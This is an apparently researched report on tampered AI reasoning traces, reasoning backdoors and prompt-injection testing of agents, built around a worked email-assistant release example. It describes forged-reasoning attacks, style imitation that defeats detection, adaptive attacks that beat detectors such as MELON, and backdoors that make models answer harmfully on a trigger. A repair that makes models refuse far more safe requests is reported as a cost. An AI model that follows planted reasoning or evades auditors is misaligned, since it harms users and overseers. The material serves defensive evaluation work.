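Models hardly ever report tampering unless someone asks. Wang and colleagues replaced one of the assistant's turns in each of a set of conversations, then gave the conversations to 14 models and asked for more help. Fewer than 1% of each model's replies mentioned tampering. In a conversation about a Holocaust denier, the replacement was an unrelated passage about a programming tool. Claude Sonnet 4 gave a 100% probability of tampering when asked, but when told to continue, it carried on as if the passage weren't there.

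A model may also resist an insertion without identifying it, so a normal-looking answer is poor evidence that the trace is unaltered. With inserted thinking, Opus 4.5 returned to its usual preference 49% of the time, and in about half of those cases it later said that all the text was its own. With an inserted answer opening, it often identified the insertion but followed it anyway.

*Sleight of Word Benchmark* (Cetoli, 2026) tested 19 open-weight models by altering their answers during generation. Each time a model wrote "the", the software replaced it with an unrelated word such as "scarf", and the model continued from the altered text. Three of the 19 models also judged the replies. The test alters answers rather than reasoning, but it shows how models respond to tampering they haven't been warned about.

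Depending on the model, 62% to 97% of replies became incoherent, repetitive or fixated on the substituted word. Between 1% and 46% mentioned that a word was out of place, but fewer than 0.1% overall stated that a word had been substituted. Innocent explanations were more common, such as a typo, a joke or a mistake in the user's question. After the software inserted "rowboat", one model apologised and explained what it had meant to say.

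The changes did affect the models' predictions. Surprisal measures how unexpected a token is:

surprisal = −ln p(token | earlier text)

On all 19 models, average surprisal over the eight tokens after a substitution was higher than in an undisturbed answer. It rose most on gpt-oss-20b, which commented on the strange word in only 13% of replies. An operator with access to a model's probabilities could look for stretches of high surprisal in a stored trace, but Cetoli didn't measure how often genuine text would raise a false alarm. This check might also miss forged reasoning written in the model's own style, since such text might not raise surprisal.

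### The bias towards yes

Cetoli looked for unprompted reactions because asking a model directly whether it detected something can distort the result. Citing Hahami and colleagues, Cetoli reports that models tend to answer yes to such questions. A model that always says yes scores 100% on a test with only altered traces, but 50%, the same as guessing, when half the traces are genuine.

One of the results in *Prefill Awareness* lacks this control. Opus 4.5 disowned 88% of transcripts in which an AI agent had misbehaved. Another model had written all of them, so Opus 4.5 was right each time it disowned one. But the researchers had no transcripts of Opus 4.5 itself misbehaving, so nobody knows how many of those it would also have disowned. It might have disowned many, since Claude Opus 4.6 disowned most of its own successful work in the coding test.

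A tendency to agree biases a model toward calling a trace altered when the question is "Did someone change this?" and toward calling it genuine when the question is "Did you write every word?" This could explain some of the low scores for the second wording in the table. Asking both questions would help to reveal the bias.

The genuine traces also need to resemble the suspect one in format, length and outcome. Gemini 2.5 Pro misidentified a successful coding run by Claude Sonnet 4.5 as its own and wrote, "I remember the whole thinking process." In another test, the evaluation software added hidden tags to some messages when it reloaded them from a log. Removing the tags changed Opus 4.5's answers on chat transcripts by 24 percentage points. An investigator who compares a reloaded trace with freshly generated ones could easily mistake the effects of reloading for tampering.

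### From an answer to a verdict

Suppose an investigator asks Claude Sonnet 4.5 about a suspicious passage, and other evidence already suggests a 10% chance that someone inserted it. In *Prefill Awareness*, this model disowned 66% of inserted answer openings and 2.6% of its own. Those rates are for answers, but the calculation is the same for reasoning:

odds afterwards = odds beforehand × (share of altered texts that get this reply / share of genuine texts that get this reply)

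Before the model answers, the odds of tampering are 1 to 9. If the model's answer is "not me", the investigator multiplies those odds by 0.66/0.026, or about 25, which gives odds of about 2.8 to 1, a 74% chance of tampering. If the answer is "me", the multiplier is 0.34/0.974, or about 0.35, and the chance falls to 4%.

The last two columns assume that the attacker imitated the model's style, which lowered the detection rate to 3%.

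| Chance beforehand | "Not me" | "Me" | "Not me", style imitated | "Me", style imitated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20% | 0.4% | 1% | 1% |
| 10% | 74% | 4% | 11% | 10% |
| 50% | 96% | 26% | 54% | 50% |

A 74% chance of tampering is a good reason to discard the reasoning and run the task again, but not to accuse anyone. If the attacker is a skilled imitator, neither reply changes the odds much. An investigator who doesn't know how careful the attacker was should give little weight to a reply of "me".

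### Backdoors in the reasoning

Neither of the checks described so far can detect a reasoning backdoor, which is a trigger planted in training that redirects the model's reasoning. The model itself generates the redirected reasoning, so the text will match a protected record, and any model output claiming to have written it will be correct.

Ordinary testing may not reveal the backdoor either. In *Unreal Thinking*, three backdoored models with 3 to 7 billion parameters gave harmful answers at least 90% of the time when the trigger was present and at most 3% of the time when it wasn't.

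The paper also tests a repair that doesn't require finding the trigger. The defender fine-tunes the model on examples in which it considers whether the request is safe, works on the task, and then checks whether its planned response is compatible with its safety assessment. This training replaces the attacker's pattern of reasoning with a safer one.

| Model | Harmful answers with trigger, before → after | Safe requests refused, before → after |
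|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-7B | 99% → 0% | 15% → 34% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99% → 1% | 16% → 30% |
| Llama3.2-3B | 99% → 0% | 14% → 22% |

The repair worked well against this backdoor, but the repaired models refused many more harmless requests. Two of the models also became slightly more compliant with a separate set of unsafe requests that didn't contain the trigger. Qwen2.5-7B, for example, fully complied with 10% of them, up from 3%.

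The method depends on the model recognising that a response is unsafe. A backdoor that makes an agent approve the wrong invoice might not look unsafe, and the paper doesn't test that kind of backdoor. Fine-tuning also requires access to the weights, so a customer of a hosted model can't use it.

### An auditor that reads each step

An independent auditor can check a trace without changing the model that wrote it. Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained small models to do this in *TraceGuard*. The auditor reads the question, the reasoning and the answer, and labels each step as supported or unsupported. The first unsupported step is called the point of fracture. The auditor then gives a verdict of "benign" or "backdoor".

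In one example, the problem requires subtracting 125 from 813, but the third step adds them. The fourth step does correct arithmetic with the result. The auditor should mark the third step as the place where the reasoning breaks and the fourth as unsupported too, because it depends on the third. An early version of the auditor accepted both steps because the ordinary mathematical wording around the mistake influenced it more than the wrong sign did.

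The researchers built the training traces to discourage such shortcuts:

1. They generated many corrupted traces of three kinds. In the first, the reasoning applies a rule that the task doesn't allow. In the second, a hidden condition switches the model to a different way of reasoning. In the third, the model settles on an answer and then justifies it.
2. They selected traces that break at a variety of points. Unauthorised rules usually appear late and premature answers early, so an auditor could otherwise guess the attack from the position alone.
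3. They added a label and an explanation to every step. Two other models checked these, partly to remove stock phrases that might reveal the label, and the researchers kept only the traces that both models approved.
4. They reviewed a sample by hand and discarded traces with remaining flaws.

The auditor first learned from 4,000 traces, including genuine ones. Reinforcement learning then rewarded it for using the right format, reaching the right verdict, finding the unsupported steps, and giving a verdict consistent with its labels. If G is the set of steps that are really unsupported and K is the set the auditor marks, the reward for finding them is:

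r = a |K ∩ G| − b |G \ K| − c |K \ G|

The three terms count correct marks, missed steps and false alarms, and a, b and c are their weights. If steps 3 and 4 are unsupported and the auditor marks 3 and 5, it earns a − b − c.

This second stage reduced false alarms on genuine traces from 9.1% to 7.0% for the auditor based on Qwen3-4B, and from 22.3% to 14.1% for the one based on Llama-3.2-3B. Those rates are still high for a company that audits thousands of traces a day.

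To test unfamiliar attacks, Guo and colleagues trained auditors only on genuine traces and traces with a hidden condition, then tested them on the other two kinds. The scores below are F1 scores out of 100, which account for both missed attacks and false alarms. For the strict verdict, the auditor also had to label every step correctly.

| Auditor's base model | Unauthorised rule, strict verdict | Unauthorised rule, point of fracture | Premature answer, strict verdict | Premature answer, point of fracture |
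|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 80.1 | 85.7 | 82.3 | 86.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | 93.1 | 95.2 | 93.9 | 94.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 86.7 | 92.0 | 87.4 | 91.9 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 93.5 | 96.6 | 93.5 | 96.4 |

Qwen3-4B scored only just over one point lower on the strict verdict than when it was trained on all three kinds. The auditors had apparently learned something general about unsupported steps.

Unfamiliar subject matter lowered scores much more. Qwen3-4B's strict score on symbolic puzzles was 48 points lower after training only on commonsense questions than after training on all subjects. The study covers only commonsense, arithmetic and symbolic problems, so an operator would need to test the auditor on legal or financial reasoning before using it for either.

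A large model may not need the special training. GPT-5.6-Terra, given only instructions, scored above 99 on all three kinds of attack. It also generated some of the study's traces, which may have made the test easier for it. A small auditor, however, can run on a single graphics card, so an operator doesn't have to send private reasoning to another company.

### Coherent forgeries and honest mistakes

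An auditor like this checks whether the reasoning holds together, not who wrote it. If an attacker replaces a trace with another valid solution to the same problem, every step is supported and the auditor will probably pass it. A more harmful forgery could also pass when the question has no single right answer. For example, an attacker who wants an agent to choose a particular supplier can write sensible reasons for choosing it.

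The auditor also needs the raw trace, which customers of most hosted models don't have.

Models make arithmetic mistakes, abandon approaches and contradict themselves even when nobody has tampered with their reasoning. TraceGuard's training rewards a verdict of "backdoor" whenever a trace has at least one unsupported step, so TraceGuard has no separate verdict for mistakes the model made on its own. A "backdoor" verdict is a good reason not to use the reasoning, but it doesn't establish that anyone attacked the model.

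Where a protected record exists, comparing it with the audit narrows down the possibilities:

| | Audit finds no break | Audit finds a break |
|---|---|---|
| Trace matches the record | No sign of tampering, though the model may have followed a plausible falsehood in its input | An honest mistake, a backdoor, misleading input or a false alarm |
| Trace differs from the record | A coherent forgery, or a harmless change such as new formatting | A clumsy forgery, or an edit to reasoning that was already flawed |

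If the trace matches but the reasoning is faulty, the investigator can rerun the task several times with the original input and with reworded versions. An ordinary mistake will often appear in some runs and not others. An error that appears whenever a certain phrase is present, and not otherwise, is much stronger evidence of a backdoor. The test can still miss a trigger that survives rewording, such as a topic or a combination of names.

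## Testing whether the defences hold

Before a company releases an assistant that summarises documents from outside the company and can send email for its users, whoever approves the release needs to know how often an attack on the finished product would succeed. They can't work this out from results for the individual defences, because those results vary so much with the model, the task and the attacker.

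### Setting up the test

The tester first lists the routes by which an outsider could reach the model's reasoning in this product.

| Route | Is it open here? | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Forged reasoning or false claims in a document | Yes, to anyone who can get a document to a user | The main attack test |
| Control tokens in a document | Depends on the tokenizer or the hosting company | Look for reserved token IDs, or ask the host how it encodes them |
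| Prefill or editable reasoning | Only if the application passes such fields on | Send one from a user's device and confirm that the server rejects it |
| Replayed reasoning blocks | Only if users can import or edit saved sessions | Insert a block from another conversation and another account |
| Long padding | Yes | Repeat the main attacks inside very long documents |
| A planted trigger | Only if the weights or an adapter come from an untrusted supplier | Compare behaviour with and without suspect phrases, though this may miss the trigger |

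The company should define what counts as a successful attack before testing starts. For this assistant, the most important case is a call to the email tool that the user didn't request. The tester should count the call even if another safeguard blocks the email, and record blocked emails separately. Otherwise, a strong outer safeguard could hide the model's vulnerability to attack.

Small details in the definition of a successful attack can change the result. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, counted an attack as successful only if the agent called the right tool with almost exactly the right contents. Under that rule, an email that reached the attacker with a reworded message could count as a failed attack, although the company would probably consider the attack successful.

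The attacker's goals in that study were harmless actions unrelated to the user's task. A model may refuse a harmful action because it recognises the harm, without noticing that the request came from a document. The company should therefore test both harmless and harmful requests, such as one to send a stranger a greeting and one to send a stranger a confidential file.

A test should also have a real user make each request, as Edelman and colleagues did for a control. If the assistant sends an email in 9 of 50 runs when a document asks for it, but in 45 of 50 when the user asks, it usually recognises the source. If it sends the email in only 10 of 50 runs when the user asks, it was mostly refusing the request itself, and it might follow a more innocent-sounding request in a document.

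The test should use the exact model version, reasoning effort, system text, tools and safeguards that the company will release. According to VentureBeat, an attack on Claude Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, but 17.8% of single attempts succeeded in a graphical interface with extended thinking.

Testers should present each malicious request as a plain command, as text in a user's voice, and as reasoning in the deployed model's own style, with and without tags. In tests by Illendula and colleagues, agents ignored every plain command but followed some of the forged reasoning. If the provider hides the model's reasoning, testers can only approximate its style, so a good result is less reassuring.

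The tester then reads the tool calls and any available reasoning as well as the summary, because private data may appear only in the reasoning, and an agent can send an unwanted email and still write a normal summary. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) describes a public competition in which attackers tried to take over agents without the user noticing. The 464 participants made more than 272,000 attacks, and all 13 models failed at least some of the time.

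### Why fixed tests overstate safety

A fixed test uses attacks written in advance, so a developer can adjust a defence until it passes. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences with adaptive attacks. Their automated attacks propose a text, score the system's response, and use the most promising attempts to write better ones.

They tested most of the defences for agents on 80 AgentDojo scenarios, with up to 800 queries for each. These are the results on Gemini 2.5 Pro, now an old model:

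| Defence | Success of a fixed attack | Success of adaptive attacks | Median queries needed | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| Spotlighting (delimiters in the prompt) | 28% | 99% | 14 | 75% |
| Repeating the user's request | 21% | 95% | 14 | 73% |
| Protect AI (detector) | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| PIGuard (detector) | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |
| PromptGuard (detector) | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
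| Model Armor (detector) | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
| MELON (second run) | 0% | 89% | 20 | 58% |

The medians leave out scenarios where the attacker never succeeded. Training-based defences did no better. The attack success rate against Meta-SecAlign rose from a reported 2% to 96%, and attacks on StruQ and on Circuit Breakers, a defence against jailbreaks, succeeded every time. GPT-5 Mini with no added defence resisted the fixed attack in every scenario, but adaptive attacks succeeded in 75% of them.

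A defence should be tested against attackers who know how it works, as results for MELON show. MELON runs the agent a second time, asking it only to summarise the tool results, and raises an alarm if the agent makes the same tool calls again. On Llama-3.3-70B, attackers who didn't know this succeeded 76% of the time. Attackers who did know wrote text that had a different effect in the second run, and succeeded 95% of the time.

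Nasr and colleagues held a competition with more than 500 participants. At least one participant succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios also given to the automated search, which succeeded in 69% of them. The comparison favours the humans, since many of them tried each scenario and the search had one run. A company that can't hold a competition of this size can still give a few skilled testers the full details of its defences and a few days to break them.

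Automated scoring needs checking too. One of the attacking models learned to raise its score by repeating a phrase many times, so the higher score was not evidence of a weakness in the defence. Nasr and colleagues checked every successful attack by hand. A company should do the same and also read a sample of the failed attacks.

Later studies mostly agree. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), the highest attack success rate on Qwen3-4B, averaged across defences, rose from 21.7% with fixed attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones. *PIArena* (2026) reports that defences that work on one benchmark often fail on others. *AutoDojo* (2026), which covers ten defences and five models, adds that vague user tasks are particularly vulnerable. The email assistant's tests should therefore include requests like "deal with this document" as well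 as "summarise this in three sentences".

Training against much stronger attacks can still help, as SecPO's results suggest. Nasr and colleagues left out designs that plan before reading untrusted text, such as CaMeL, because the attacks they used would be bound to fail in most of the chosen scenarios.

### Stronger attackers

Kurakin and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, updated this work with a team of 16 AI agents that share notes and compare their best attempts. The agents could make 320 attempts in each of 100 scenarios. The table gives the share of scenarios in which they succeeded. The researchers had turned off the Gemini models' external safeguards.

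| Target | Gemini 3.6 Flash attacking, 150 attempts | Gemini 4 Argon attacking, 150 attempts | Gemini 4 Argon attacking, all attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 83% | 97% | 99% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 24% | 66% | 90% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0% | 13% | 34% |
| Kimi K3 | 91% | 95% | 99% |
| GLM-5.3 | 92% | 99% | 99% |

The weaker attacker wasn't good enough to find Gemini 4 Argon's weaknesses, so the model looks perfectly safe in the first column. A similar problem arose in *RAISED* (2026), where an automated attacker never received a signal it could use to improve. The paper rightly does not count that failed attack as evidence of robustness.

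Attackers also succeed more often when they can reuse strategies from earlier scenarios. When Gemini 4 Argon attacked Gemini 3.8 Flash without any prepared strategies, it succeeded in 65% of scenarios within 150 attempts. When it could save successful strategies and reuse them, it succeeded in 95%.

Seeing the target's reasoning also helped the attacker. With Gemini 3.8 Flash as the attacker, the success rate against Gemini 4 Argon rose from 0% to 8%. A company that can see its model's raw reasoning should show it to the testers, even if real attackers won't have it.

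### What the developers report

Developers publish injection results in system cards, the documents that describe a model's tests and risks. Their figures measure quite different things:

| Model | Test | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Graphical interface, up to 200 attempts | 17.8% at one attempt, 78.6% by the 200th; 57.1% by the 200th with safeguards |
| Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) | Coding, adaptive attacker, 200 attempts per scenario | 0.41% per attempt, with probes |
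| GPT-5.6 Sol (August 2026) | Direct attacks written by another model | About 0.05% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna (August 2026) | Indirect attacks on agents | 3.77%, 3.32% and 2.94% |
| Recent Gemini models (autumn 2026) | Attacks reused from Gray Swan's public competition | Below 1% |

The number of attempts for Mythos 5 comes from Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy that reviewed the card. Claude Opus 5's rates in coding were also below 1%. The OpenAI figures come from TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, which warns that they aren't the probability of a breach in real use. Kurakin and colleagues give the Gemini figure, but it guarantees little, since Gemini 4 Argon failed in 34% of the scenarios in their own tests.

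Companies' results are hard to compare because their tests differ. VentureBeat contrasts OpenAI's robustness score of 0.963, for known attacks in one setting, with Anthropic's 31.5% attack success rate, for an adaptive attacker in 129 browser environments. Anthropic's figure looks much worse, but it comes from a much harder test.

None of these rates measures forged reasoning separately. An adaptive attacker may have tried it, but an overall average doesn't show how well it worked, so the company has to measure that itself.

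Newer models also have system cards. OpenAI published one for GPT-6 Astra in September, and the card for Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 has a section on prompt injection (Mowshowitz, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, 2026). A company that deploys one of these models should use the rates for that model, not those of its predecessors. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that seeing no failures in its alignment tests does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings, and this applies equally to tests of defences against prompt injection.

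### What a clean result proves

Suppose all 50 attacks on the email assistant fail. If the true success rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no successes in *n* independent attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For large *n*, this is close to 3/n.

| Attempts, all unsuccessful | True rate could still be as high as |
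|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

This is a one-sided limit. The two-sided intervals that some studies use are slightly wider.

The attempts have to be independent. Running each of ten documents five times gives 50 results, but if the outcome depends mostly on the document, the evidence is closer to ten attempts than to 50. The limit also applies only to attacks like the ones tested, so a test of plain commands, however large, doesn't establish a limit for forged reasoning.

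### Repeated attempts

An attacker who can send one document can usually send a hundred. With a success rate of *p* per attempt, the chance of at least one success in *k* independent attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

At a rate of 1%, this gives 63% for 100 attempts. At 0.1%, it gives 10%.

Real attempts are seldom independent. If each attack on Claude Opus 4.6 had an independent 17.8% chance of success, ten attempts would produce at least one success 86% of the time, but the measured figure was 78.6% after 200 attempts. Some scenarios are probably much harder to attack than others, so repeating the attack on the harder ones achieves little.

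Learning has the opposite effect, making attackers succeed more often than the formula predicts. Gemini 4 Argon's agents succeeded against their own model in 13% of scenarios within 150 attempts. At a constant rate, that would have risen to about 26% by 320 attempts, but it reached 34%. The formula is therefore a rough guide, and the company should measure success over many attempts directly, with an attacker who learns from each one.

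### Defences that fail together

If the assistant's detector misses 5% of attacks and its model follows 5%, it is tempting to multiply the two and expect only 0.25% to succeed. The correct calculation is:

P(both fail) = P(detector misses) × P(model follows, if the detector missed)

Attacks that the detector misses may also be harder for the model to recognise. If the model follows half of them, 2.5% of all attacks succeed, which is ten times the first estimate.

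In Nasr and colleagues' tests, adaptive attacks succeeded in 61% of scenarios against Llama-3.3-70B with the PIGuard detector. Adding a second defence, by replacing the model with the Llama version of Meta-SecAlign, made no useful difference, as attacks still succeeded in 64% of scenarios.

A second defence adds more protection if it fails for different reasons than the first. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed, but a filter in the application's own code allowed no leaks in 15,000 attacks. That filter protected secrets planted for the test, but nobody can list every private fact an email might contain. A rule about recipients is easier to enforce. The email software could accept only addresses the user typed or chose, regardless of the model's reasoning.

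### Measuring the cost

The company also needs to run ordinary tasks with the defences on and off. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes measuring how many tasks are completed, how often the user is asked for approval and how much computation the defences add, as well as how often attacks succeed. In Nasr and colleagues' tests, two of the detectors cut the share of ordinary tasks that Gemini 2.5 Pro completed from 74% to 39%.

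For the email assistant, the tester should check whether the summaries are still accurate and whether the emails users requested still go out. The documents should include some likely to cause false alarms, such as a security newsletter that quotes an attack or a bug report about reasoning markers. The sample-size table applies to false alarms too.

Session checks need a separate test because single-document runs won't trigger them. The tester should shorten a long conversation, edit an earlier message, switch models, and resume a session the next day. They should record any errors or drop in the quality of the work.

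### Deciding whether to release

The person signing off should set the limits before seeing the results, since it's easy to find reasons to accept a disappointing number afterwards. For serious harms, such as sending a confidential file to a stranger, they should require a control that works even when the model follows the attack. A measured success rate is more suitable for smaller harms, such as an unnecessary email to a colleague.

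Suppose an adaptive attacker makes 1,000 independent attempts and the model tries to send an unwanted email in four of them. With the rule about recipients in place, the rule blocks all four emails, and the company can reasonably release the assistant if its ordinary work is still good. Without the rule, the measured rate of 0.4% implies a 33% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts. The true rate could be as high as 0.9%, which would raise that chance to about 60%. The company should therefore add the rule, require the user to confirm each email, or release the assistant without the ability to send any.

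A false summary is harder to prevent because restricting the email tool doesn't affect it. If users will make important decisions based on the summaries, the approval should require them to check the original document.

The sign-off record should state the model version, settings, attacker, number of attempts, successes of each kind and effects on ordinary work. Approval should lapse when the model, the tools, the system text or a provider's safeguard changes. It should also have an expiry date, because attackers improve even when the product stays the same. Google describes its search for new injection attacks on Workspace, its office software, as continuous.
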